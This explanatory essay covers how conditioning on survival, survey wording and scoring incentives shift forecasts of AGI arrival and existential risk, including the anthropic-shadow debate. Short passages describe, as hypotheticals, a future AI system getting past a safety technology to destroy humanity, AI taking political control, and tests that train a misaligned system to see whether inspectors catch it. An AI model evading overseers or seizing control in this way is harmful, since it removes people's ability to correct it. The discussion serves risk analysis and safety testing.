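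If AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field by then, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would then be worth less, and work that takes years to mature, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government, would be worth more. Ord's example was Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

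He applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For projects that take five to ten years, he guessed that allowing for AI timelines would leave someone's best option unchanged about half the time.

The 80% figure does not account for how valuable the author's alternative work could be if AI comes early. If that work is worth 1 whether AI comes early or late, the book is the better choice only if it is worth more than 1.25 in the late case. If the alternative is instead worth 10 when AI comes early, its expected value is 2.8, and the book has to be worth more than 3.5 in the late case. Ord acknowledged that neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He also noted that a person's best option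 is often several times better than the second best, so some books would still be worth writing.

One reader disagreed with his view of the field. The reader argued that many people who study problems other than alignment assume there will be time to solve them, and rarely ask how to solve them if AI comes soon. If so, the field may be doing a lot of technical work that assumes short timelines and still be badly prepared for early AI in other ways.

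In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thought governments' neglect of early AI was a bigger mistake than his colleagues' overconfidence in it. He compared the problem to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or after more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would take too long to help in an early eruption.

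Ord did not think each person had to prepare for every date. A five-year project might lose 20% or even half of its expected value because AI could come first, but that loss matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He thought people who can help immediately should keep doing so, while those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Some of them will find that AI arrived before they finished, but Ord considered wanting to avoid that regret a common planning mistake.

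## How surviving changes the estimated date of advanced AI

Forecasters often attach a condition to their estimates of when AI will arrive, such as "assuming no catastrophe happens first". This can mean either conditioning on survival (keeping only the futures in which no catastrophe has happened) or removing a risk (asking what would happen if that cause of catastrophe did not exist). The same beliefs can give very different dates for AGI under the two readings.

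### War avoided and war removed

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant illustrated the difference in a 2018 post, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She thinks that AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if nuclear war were impossible, and that an extinction-level nuclear war would be equally likely at any time in that period if AGI were impossible. The two dates are independent, Alice worries about no other catastrophe, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

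If war were impossible, the median date for AGI would be 50 years away. Conditioning on no war happening first keeps only the futures in which AGI comes before war. The chance that war has not struck is 90% by year 10 but only 10% by year 90. A future with AGI due in year 10 is therefore nine times as likely to be kept as one with AGI due in year 90, which moves the estimated date earlier.

The probability density for AGI in year t is proportional to 1 − t/100. Scaling it so that the total probability is one, and adding it up to year t, gives

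P(AGI by year t, given no war first) = 1 − (1 − t/100)²

This reaches one half when t = 100 × (1 − √½), so the median is 29.3 years. Garrabrant's post gives Alice's median as 33 years, but that is the mean of the distribution (33.3 years).

| Years from now | Chance of AGI with war removed | Alice's plain forecast | Chance of AGI given no war first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 25 | 25% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
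| 50 | 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 75 | 75% | 46.9% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The plain forecast applies no condition and removes no risk. It reaches 50% only after 100 years, because war comes first in half of all futures. Alice could honestly answer 29, 50 or 100 years, depending on how she interpreted the question.

Garrabrant thought that most people, when asked for a date "conditioned on" no collapse, answer as if collapse couldn't happen, without saying so. He considered this the more useful question anyway, because it lets two people compare their views about AGI without first agreeing about how likely war is. But some people take the wording literally, so averaging everyone's answers mixes two different quantities. One commenter expected that better wording would hardly change survey results, because nearly everyone already answers as if collapse couldn't happen.

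The two answers are far apart for Alice because she thinks war is as likely as AGI. By Ord's estimates, existential risks other than AI total about 0.09% a year. If Alice kept her beliefs about AGI but replaced her estimate of the risk of war with a steady risk of that size, conditioning on survival would move her median from 50 years to about 49. The wording matters more if "collapse" includes disasters that people would recover from, because those are more likely.

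Conditioning can also have odd effects at the boundary of what counts as a catastrophe. Another commenter imagined expecting people to reach another planet in 50 years if all goes well, and later if there is an economic disaster or a pandemic. The worse the possible disaster, the later the expected date. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, conditioning excludes those futures, and the expected date becomes earlier even though the outlook has worsened.

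### Redrawing the futures that end in war

Garrabrant proposed a procedure that gives Alice's 50 years without requiring her to imagine a world where war is impossible. She draws a future at random and keeps it if it ends with AGI. If it ends with war in year 40, she replaces it with a draw from the futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened before year 40. If the replacement ends with war in year 70, she draws again from the futures in which neither has happened before year 70, and she continues until a draw ends with AGI.

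Ordinary conditioning also discards a future that ends with war in year 40, but it can replace it with any surviving future, including one in which AGI arrives in year 5. Under Garrabrant's procedure, the replacement can't have AGI before year 40, so it adds no probability to early dates.

The result is exactly 50 years because the procedure doesn't change AGI's hazard rate. Among Alice's futures that are still intact in year t, that rate is 1 ÷ (100 − t). When a war occurs, the procedure switches to another future that is intact at the same moment and has the same hazard rate, so AGI arrives on the same schedule as it would if war did not exist.

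The procedure works for Alice because her two dates are independent. One commenter objected that if both depend on a third factor, such as the pace of technology or the state of politics, it is unclear what the procedure measures. Suppose half of all futures are tense and half are calm. In the tense futures, AGI would arrive in year 8, but half of them have a war in year 5. In the calm futures, AGI arrives in year 30 and no war occurs.

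With war removed, AGI arrives in year 8 in half of all futures. Garrabrant's procedure replaces the tense futures that end in war with a mix of tense and calm ones, so AGI arrives in year 8 in a third of the resulting futures. Ordinary conditioning on no war also gives a third. In this example, conditioning makes AGI look later than removing war does, the opposite of Alice's case.

Another commenter suggested that military conflict could create such a connection, because it raises the risk of nuclear war and also gives governments a motive to build powerful AI. Military conflict similarly encouraged the development of early computers such as ENIAC, which calculated artillery tables. The commenter who made the original objection thought it simpler to ask what Alice would predict if the other dangers were removed. That question is clearer, but to answer it she still has to judge how the causes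 are related, as with any competing risks.

### Conditioning on surviving AI

AGI can cause an existential catastrophe, so assuming that humanity survives makes the estimated date of AGI later. In the 2022 answer to Lifland's question, AGI had a 37% chance of arriving before 2040 and was more dangerous the earlier it arrived. Suppose that any catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives, and that nothing else threatens humanity.

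In 20.85% of futures, AGI arrives before 2040 and causes a catastrophe. In 16.15%, it arrives before 2040 and goes well. In the remaining 63%, it has not arrived. Given that the world is intact in 2040, the chance that AGI has already arrived is

16.15 ÷ (16.15 + 63) = 20.4%

We can also condition on humanity coming through AGI whenever it arrives, in 2030 or in 2090. Over all dates, this happens in 49.55% of futures, so the chance of an arrival before 2040 is

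16.15 ÷ 49.55 = 32.6%

| AGI arrives before | Forecast with no condition | Given that the world is intact at that date | Given that humanity comes through AGI, whenever it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 2040 | 37% | 20.4% | 32.6% |
| 2060 | 62% | 43.0% | 57.8% |

Knowing that the world is intact in 2040 lowers the estimate so much because it rules out catastrophes only from AGI that arrived before then. This removes more than half the probability of early arrival but none of the probability of later arrival, because any catastrophe from later AGI would happen after 2040. Knowing that humanity survives AGI whenever it arrives rules out catastrophes at every date. This removes nearly as large a share of the probability of late arrival as of early arrival, so the timeline shifts only because early AGI is somewhat more dangerous. If the risk were 50% at every date,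 knowing that humanity survives AGI whenever it arrives would leave the chance of arrival before 2040 at 37%, while knowing only that the world is intact in 2040 would lower it to about 23%.

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) gives another set of risks, which are 50% for AGI arriving before 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. Combining these with the same arrival chances, and using 15% for all arrivals after 2060, gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives before 2040 if the world is intact then, and 32% if humanity survives AGI whenever it arrives. The two results are much closer together because these risks are lower, so they remove fewer of the early arrivals, and because they fall more steeply with time.

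The estimate also depends on the assumption that catastrophe follows at once. In the earlier example, the last deaths come ten years after people lose control. If "intact" means only that people are still alive, the chance that AGI has arrived by 2040 rises from 20% to 33%, because people alive in 2040 may already have lost control to an AI that will later kill them.

A forecast that assumes "no catastrophe" without saying which kind may combine both effects. Alice gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years if war were impossible. If we know only that no war has happened by year 50, the chance that AGI has arrived is 60%, because AGI may be the reason there was no war. If half of all AGI arrivals cause an immediate catastrophe, and we know that neither war nor AI has destroyed the world by year 50, that chance falls to 43%.

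### The conditions in current forecasts

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Most respondents probably removed such disruptions from their model, but someone could also read the instruction as conditioning on a world where none happened.

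Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, without being told to assume that science continues. Their combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues did not know why the answers differed so much. They mentioned expected disruption as one possible reason. But the occupations question also followed several questions about particular jobs, and respondents may have thought more about physical work or about companies adopting the machines.

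Disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. Suppose that AI and a permanent halt to science each have a constant yearly chance, and that AI would have a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years if no halt were possible. To stretch those 24 years to 93, the yearly chance of a halt would have to be just under 3%, about the same as AI's. Probably few AI researchers think a halt is that likely. Temporary disruptions could also contribute, but they would have to be long or frequent.

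The wording of a survey question can change these dates a great deal even when the condition stays the same. When respondents named the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, their answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years. When others instead gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years, the figure was 34 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people optimistic about AI are more likely to take part.

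The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the 1,580 respondents included in the analysis gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal the survey samples from.

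The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. At that level of risk, assuming that we survive AI makes little difference to its estimated date. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and a 10% chance of causing an immediate catastrophe whenever it arrives. If the world is still intact in 2042, the chance that AI has arrived by then is about 47%.

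#### A median that assumes AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for AGI on the condition that it arrives before 2100. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

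AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding, so a later date than other forecasters give doesn't necessarily reflect slower expected progress.

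Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives an approximate unconditional forecast:

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So a 2050 median implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. By the same multiplication, the superforecasters' forecast implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

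As with the tournament's medians, these results are only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 80% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives a 25%, 16% and 76% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 25%. To get the exact median, the institute would need to multiply each person's answers first.

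In the other 20%, AGI might be too difficult to build, governments might prevent it, or another catastrophe might come first. The 20% could also include futures in which AGI kills everyone before the panellists can agree that it exists. The published medians don't divide the 20% among these possibilities, so nobody can use them to calculate when AGI would arrive if no other catastrophe came first.

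#### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts apply only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group acknowledges that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between its old and new dates may therefore come from a change in the question being forecast.

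One of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder, which is an earlier milestone than AGI, is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it.

To turn the 60% into a plain forecast, we also need to estimate how likely a slowdown is and in which futures it would happen. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow AI enough to prevent an automated coder by 2030. If slowdowns are equally likely whether AI would otherwise have come early or late, the plain forecast is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. If they happen only in futures where AI would otherwise have arrived by 2030, because people become alarmed only in those futures, it is 60 − 25 = 35%. In this second case, conditioning on no slowdown gives 35 ÷ 75, or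 about 47%, while removing slowdowns gives 60%.

The group describes its forecasts as "conditional", but a forecast of what is technically feasible is closer to a forecast with slowdowns removed. The distinction matters especially for the AI Futures Project because it also proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted the proposal, AI would arrive later than forecast, but that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

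Sentinel, a team that forecasts emerging global risks, combines both kinds of condition. It forecast when AI would become much better than the best human at every cognitive task, "conditional on no government or self-imposed slowdown and precluding catastrophes". Its median was 2039, with a range from 2028 to 2050. "Precluding" could mean removing catastrophes or conditioning on their absence, and it may or may not cover a catastrophe that the AI itself causes. If it does, and the forecasters took the condition literally, they should have moved some probability from dangerous early arrivals to safer late ones.

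#### Dates from Metaculus

Metaculus does not make its main question about the date of AGI conditional on human survival. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives the Metaculus community forecast in February 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. But Metaculus can score a forecast only if people survive to resolve the question, so forecasters who care only about their scores should ignore futures in which AGI kills everyone. With the 2022 inputs above, and assuming every catastrophe would kill everyone immediately, ignoring those futures would lower the stated chance of AGI before 2040 from 37% to about 33%. Many forecasters probably never make this adjustment.

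The definition is likely to matter more. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires some skill at robotics, which may arrive later than AI that can do remote work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition does not require the ability to pursue long projects or to have new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI with a much lower standard. A comment on *AI risk timelines 10 chance by year X should be the headline* lists its indicators, which include a Turing test and a mathematics score in the top quarter on the SAT, an American university admissions test. A planner can learn little from the forecast date for that question about when AI could take over the world.

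### If AI prevents the other catastrophe

In Alice's example, war prevents AGI. AGI can also prevent other catastrophes, so an ordinary forecast of those catastrophes understates the danger of a world without AGI. The economist Matt Clancy had to allow for this when he used forecasts from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament to estimate whether faster science would do more harm than good. He wanted to know how likely an engineered pandemic is in a world that still resembles today's.

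Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calls that world the current epistemic regime, the period in which historical trends still help to predict a policy's effects. Human extinction or AI that transformed the economy would end it. To show why this affects the forecasts, he imagines someone who thinks there is a 90% chance each year of leaving the regime, no chance of a pandemic after that, and a certain pandemic in any year the regime continues. This person would forecast a 10% chance of a pandemic each year, despite being sure that one would happen if the regime continued.

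Clancy estimated the chance of leaving the regime by 2100 from the tournament's other questions:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| World economic growth above 15% in at least one year, his sign of transformative AI | 2.75% | 25% |
| Total chance of leaving the regime by 2100 | 3.65% | 30.1% |

He added the first two rows because he treated extinction and transformative AI as mutually exclusive. He then divided the pandemic forecasts by the chance of remaining in the regime, assuming that no pandemic happens in a future that leaves it. This raised the biosecurity experts' median forecast of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%. The superforecasters' median rose only from 4% to 4.16%, because they thought transformative AI was much less likely.

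The division probably makes the experts' adjustment too large. A future could have a pandemic in 2035 and transformative AI in 2070, but Clancy's calculation gives such futures no probability. If pandemics and departures from the regime each have a constant yearly chance, and pandemics can happen only before the departure, the experts' 10.25% would be about 12% without departures. The experts also placed most of their pandemic risk before 2050, when fewer futures would have left the regime, so the right adjustment may be smaller still. Clancy's method overstates the danger from pandemics, which he preferred to understating it.

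The adjustment depends heavily on when AI is likely to arrive. For his main model, Clancy assumed a 2% chance of leaving the regime each year, made up of 1.6 points for transformative AI, 0.3 for a major economic break and 0.08 for extinction from other causes. At that rate, the regime has a 21% chance of lasting the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Someone who accepted that rate and still forecast a 10.25% chance of a pandemic would have to believe the risk was about 20% if the regime were certain to last. Dividing 10.25% by 21% would instead give 49%, because the division ignores the years each future spends in the regime before leaving it.

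## What goes wrong in forecasts that assume survival

A forecaster can state clearly that she is assuming survival, shift her AGI dates correctly, and still misuse the result. She may treat all futures in which humanity survives as alike, or take humanity's survival so far as proof that people have made the world safer. Forecasters' incentives can also distort an estimate before anyone uses it.

### Survivors live in very different futures

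*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. The paper calls AI "extremely powerful" if it is capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop anyone from building it.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- In an alignment story, people build it, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
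- In an oversight story, people build it and can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Each story is a layer of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them works. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four together. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. They give estimates for several imaginary forecasters, and the same estimates imply how common each story is among the futures that humanity survives:

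| Imaginary forecaster | Chance of destruction | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (each layer has a 10% chance) | 66% | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Moderate optimist (each has a 50% chance) | 6% | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Alignment fan | 22% | 13% | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 48% | 10% | 55% | 26% | 10% |

The pessimist expects extremely powerful AI in 81% of all futures but in only 45% of those where humanity survives. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year without such AI and by 20% with it. The pessimist's average growth forecast given survival is then about 10%. A finance ministry that planned for that rate would be wrong in every surviving future, because growth would be either 2% or 20%.

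The stories also call for different work. In a technical plateau, safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation. Oversight requires tools that catch misaligned systems. Alignment may go better if people treat AI systems as partners, perhaps with rights, so that the systems have less reason to compete with people. A ban may depend on an accident that frightens governments into acting. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

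A forecast that assumes survival could therefore make accidents look useful. Disasters will be common among the futures where humanity survives if, in many of them, it survives because a disaster led to a ban. But if a government let a disaster happen, a ban might not follow. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing a particular accident avoids the direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should try to ensure that accidents, when they happen, lead to one.

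The dangers survivors face afterwards would also depend on how they survived. Nobody has to maintain a technical plateau, but a ban has to stay in force and overseers have to keep catching dangerous systems. Human inspectors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and developers who have a safe system will be tempted to build a stronger one. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, it would have a 95% chance of doing so within 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so even small annual risks matter in their analysis.

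They also count some futures as survival that Ord would count as lost. In their terms, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. They count humanity as surviving if AI takes political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

A single forecast that assumes survival does no harm if the answer is about the same in every story, as with the number of large asteroids near the Earth. It can also serve someone who cares only about the average, such as an investor spreading money across many bets. A planner who would act differently in each story needs a separate forecast for each.

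### When survival lowers the estimate but not the risk

Survival alone can lower an estimate of the risk without making the world safer, just as better climate science made extreme warming look less likely. Suppose someone gives even odds to two possibilities, that the existential risk is 20% a decade or that it is 1% a decade, and believes that it never changes. Her estimate for the first decade is the average, 10.5%. After three safe decades, the chance that the hazard is 20% has fallen to

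0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.99³) = 34.5%

and her estimate for the next decade is 0.345 × 20% + 0.655 × 1%, or about 7.6%.

| Safe decades so far | Chance that the hazard is 20% | Estimated risk in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 3.0% |

If the hazard was 20% at the start, it is still 20%, and the survivors have been lucky.

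Suppose a second forecaster knows that the hazard began at 10.5%, and that better alignment methods and stronger governance have cut it by a tenth every decade. After three decades he puts it at 7.7%, almost the same as her estimate. But she now thinks the first decade carried a risk of only 7.6%, while he still thinks it carried 10.5%. If people abandoned the safety work, he would expect the risk to rise again, while she would expect no change.

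Both are right to lower their estimates, but a government that mistakes her kind of fall for his may credit a safety programme that achieved nothing. It may also announce that humanity has left the time of perils when it has only learned that the danger was probably smaller than it had feared.

Near misses can help tell the two cases apart. Suppose serious near misses occur at random, averaging two a decade if the hazard is 20% per decade and one a century if it is 1% per decade. Three decades without a near miss would favour the lower hazard by about 300 to 1, whereas survival alone over the same period would favour it by only 1.9 to 1. Near misses should continue at about the same rate if the hazard is constant, but become rarer if alignment and governance are improving, even as people use more AI systems and more capable ones. The count is useful only if companies keep looking for near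 misses and reporting them.

Direct tests would provide better evidence of improvement. Researchers could deliberately train a misaligned system, see whether a company's inspectors catch it, and repeat the test with each new generation of AI. They could compare companies that have adopted a safeguard with similar companies that haven't. A government could check whether its officials can shut down a dangerous system at short notice. Unlike a run of safe years, a rising success rate on such tests would be a reason to believe that the hazard itself has fallen.

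### The anthropic shadow

The two-hazard calculation treats survival as ordinary evidence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that records of past survival can mislead, because nobody can look back on a disaster that would have prevented their own existence. They called the part of history hidden in this way the "anthropic shadow".

Their simplest example concerns an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or 9.1%, would have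 an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9.1% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

The deadlier the event, the larger the underestimate. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would ever find one in their past, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates of such events based on history. They criticised the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays, which can have far more energy, have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Observers would find that record however dangerous such collisions were. They preferred a method by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, which uses the ages of planets and the Earth's fairly late formation. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated that one such disaster, a collapse of the vacuum of space, happens at a rate below one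 in a billion a year within the volume of the Milky Way.

#### Why the record may be reliable after all

Thomas (2024) replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this argument leaves out part of the evidence, because long survival is itself a sign that deadly events are rare. Once people have taken their survival into account, the eruptions in their record do point to a higher rate than the one they observe. But the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one.

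Suppose, as in the Toba example, that people have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% per period or one in 11. Survival through all 11 periods favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same as if eruptions never killed anyone. Survivors trying to work out the true rate from what they have found would therefore be wrong to apply the factor of 5.5, which is for predicting what survivors will find when the true rate is already known.

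Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where life is in no danger. Jill studies the Earth's history and could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone there, so she has no missing observations to correct for. Jack knows the same history, and the only difference between them is that he is Jack and she is Jill. Thomas argues that this difference is not evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

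The same reasoning works when nobody dies. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post, replaces extinction with a chance that each catastrophe permanently turns the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky can estimate how common the catastrophes are by counting them. Once they have the count, the colour of the sky adds no information, as a comment on the post explains. The same comment gives the example of someone who picks one of two guns, plays Russian roulette and survives. That person could not have observed their own death, but should still conclude that they probably picked the safer gun.

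Survivorship bias occurs when someone chooses cases because they survived. Thomas describes a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because he would have found such people whether or not the diet helped. If he had chosen ten people on the diet when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. An analyst who studies only the AI companies that avoided a disaster makes the same mistake as the researcher.

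By this argument, surviving the Cold War should lower people's estimate of how dangerous it was. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* starts with even odds that the latent risk was high or low, with a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction if it was high and a 90% chance if it was low. Given that humanity survived, the probability that the risk was high falls from 50% to 1.1%. The size of the drop depends on how far apart the two survival chances are. If the chance of survival under the high risk were 50% instead, the probability that the risk was high would fall only to 36%.

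#### Whether death needs special reasoning

Christopher King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about decisions. He imagined that death turns people into ghosts who can still reason but can no longer sense or affect anything. Someone who cares about outcomes should make the same choices whether death ends their reasoning or turns them into a ghost, because the outcomes are the same. But ghosts would exist after fatal disasters too, so no observers would be missing and there would be nothing to correct for.

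One reader objected that a ghost might still suffer, which would change what a person was willing to risk. King answered that his ghosts have no sensory experience by definition, but the reader thought a ghost's inner states might still matter. The reader also argued that Russian roulette players can't use what they learn from the first round unless they survive it, so the lesson is worthless. King replied that the survivor has still learned something, for example that the gun has more than one chamber.

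Another objection involved a disaster that happens only if two coins land heads in the same round. Each coin is either fair or can only land tails. If people have seen each coin land heads, but never both at once, they should put the chance of disaster in the next round at one in four, however many rounds they have survived. King agreed, but pointed out that the answer would be the same if two heads meant finding a diamond. Similarly, if two AI safeguards have each failed at different times, years without a catastrophe are little reassurance, because a catastrophe may only require both to fail on the same day.

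King also argued that if a dangerous machine broke down every time somebody tried to switch it on, the best explanation would be that something, such as a saboteur, was stopping it. Likewise, people who survive hundreds of apparently deadly AI failures should look for an unknown safeguard, or a limit on what the systems can do, before attributing their survival to luck.

#### The 200,000-year record

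In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall used the age of our species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. As Thomas describes their method, they took *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old and assumed a constant yearly hazard μ. The chance of lasting that long is then

e^(−200,000 × μ)

This survival record is about a million times more likely if the hazard is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. The researchers therefore treated about one in 14,000 as an upper estimate of the natural risk.

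Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its past, so such people would always find a long, safe history behind them. They repeated their calculation under several assumptions about how long this takes. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, and the calculation took the existence of such people as given, the survival record would provide no evidence about the hazard.

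Thomas objected that nobody should take this as given. A species is more likely to last long enough to produce scientists if the hazard is low, so the existence of scientists is evidence too. When he included that evidence, he got the original estimate back. His case is weakest on what people should believe before they know anything about who they are, which philosophers disagree about. He argues that people should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without settling that question.

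*A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow. It estimates that accounting for survivorship bias shortens the time we should expect Earth to stay habitable by a factor of only 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. It also warns that we may live on an unusually fragile planet, where a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action, such as modest warming, could set it off. If Thomas is right, survival alone gives no reason to expect such fragility, and evidence for it would have to come from climate science.

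The dispute has little direct effect on estimates of AI risk. Ćirković and colleagues limited their argument mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from the Earth's record, and noted that deep history provides little evidence about dangers that people create. Humanity has never faced superhuman AI in its 200,000 years, so its survival so far can't show that the risk is low, with or without a correction.

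### Why forecasters earn nothing for predicting extinction

Like Metaculus's AGI dates, a forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive to see the question resolve. A common rule, the Brier score, gives a forecast of p a penalty of p² if the event doesn't happen. In every future where anyone is keeping score, someone who said 30% gets a penalty of 0.09 and someone who said 0% gets none. Forecasters who want a good score therefore do best by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

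The problem also affects forecasts of disasters that people could survive. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a pandemic will kill everyone in 5% of futures and more than a tenth of humanity, but not everyone, in another 5%. Her honest estimate for a pandemic that kills more than a tenth is 10%. But she will be scored only if people survive, so the answer with the best expected score is 5 ÷ 95, or about 5.3%.

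Some Metaculus users have joked about giving low probabilities to extinction for this reason, and at least one active user suspected that not all of them were joking. Nobody knows how much this has lowered the site's estimates. Many people forecast there out of interest and may care more about honesty than points. Still, a low Metaculus estimate of extinction is weaker evidence than an equally low estimate of an event that the site could score whether or not it happened.

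The 2022 tournament tried to solve the problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. A forecaster who says 30% can win if the others also say about 30%, and the organisers can pay the reward within months.

But if she believes the risk is 30% and expects the others to say 3%, the method now makes 3% her best answer. If others reason the same way, the group's estimate can stay at 3% even if most members privately think it is too low. The method works best when the evidence is people's best guide to one another's answers, and less well when, as in the tournament, many forecasters know one another or may have seen the same earlier estimates.

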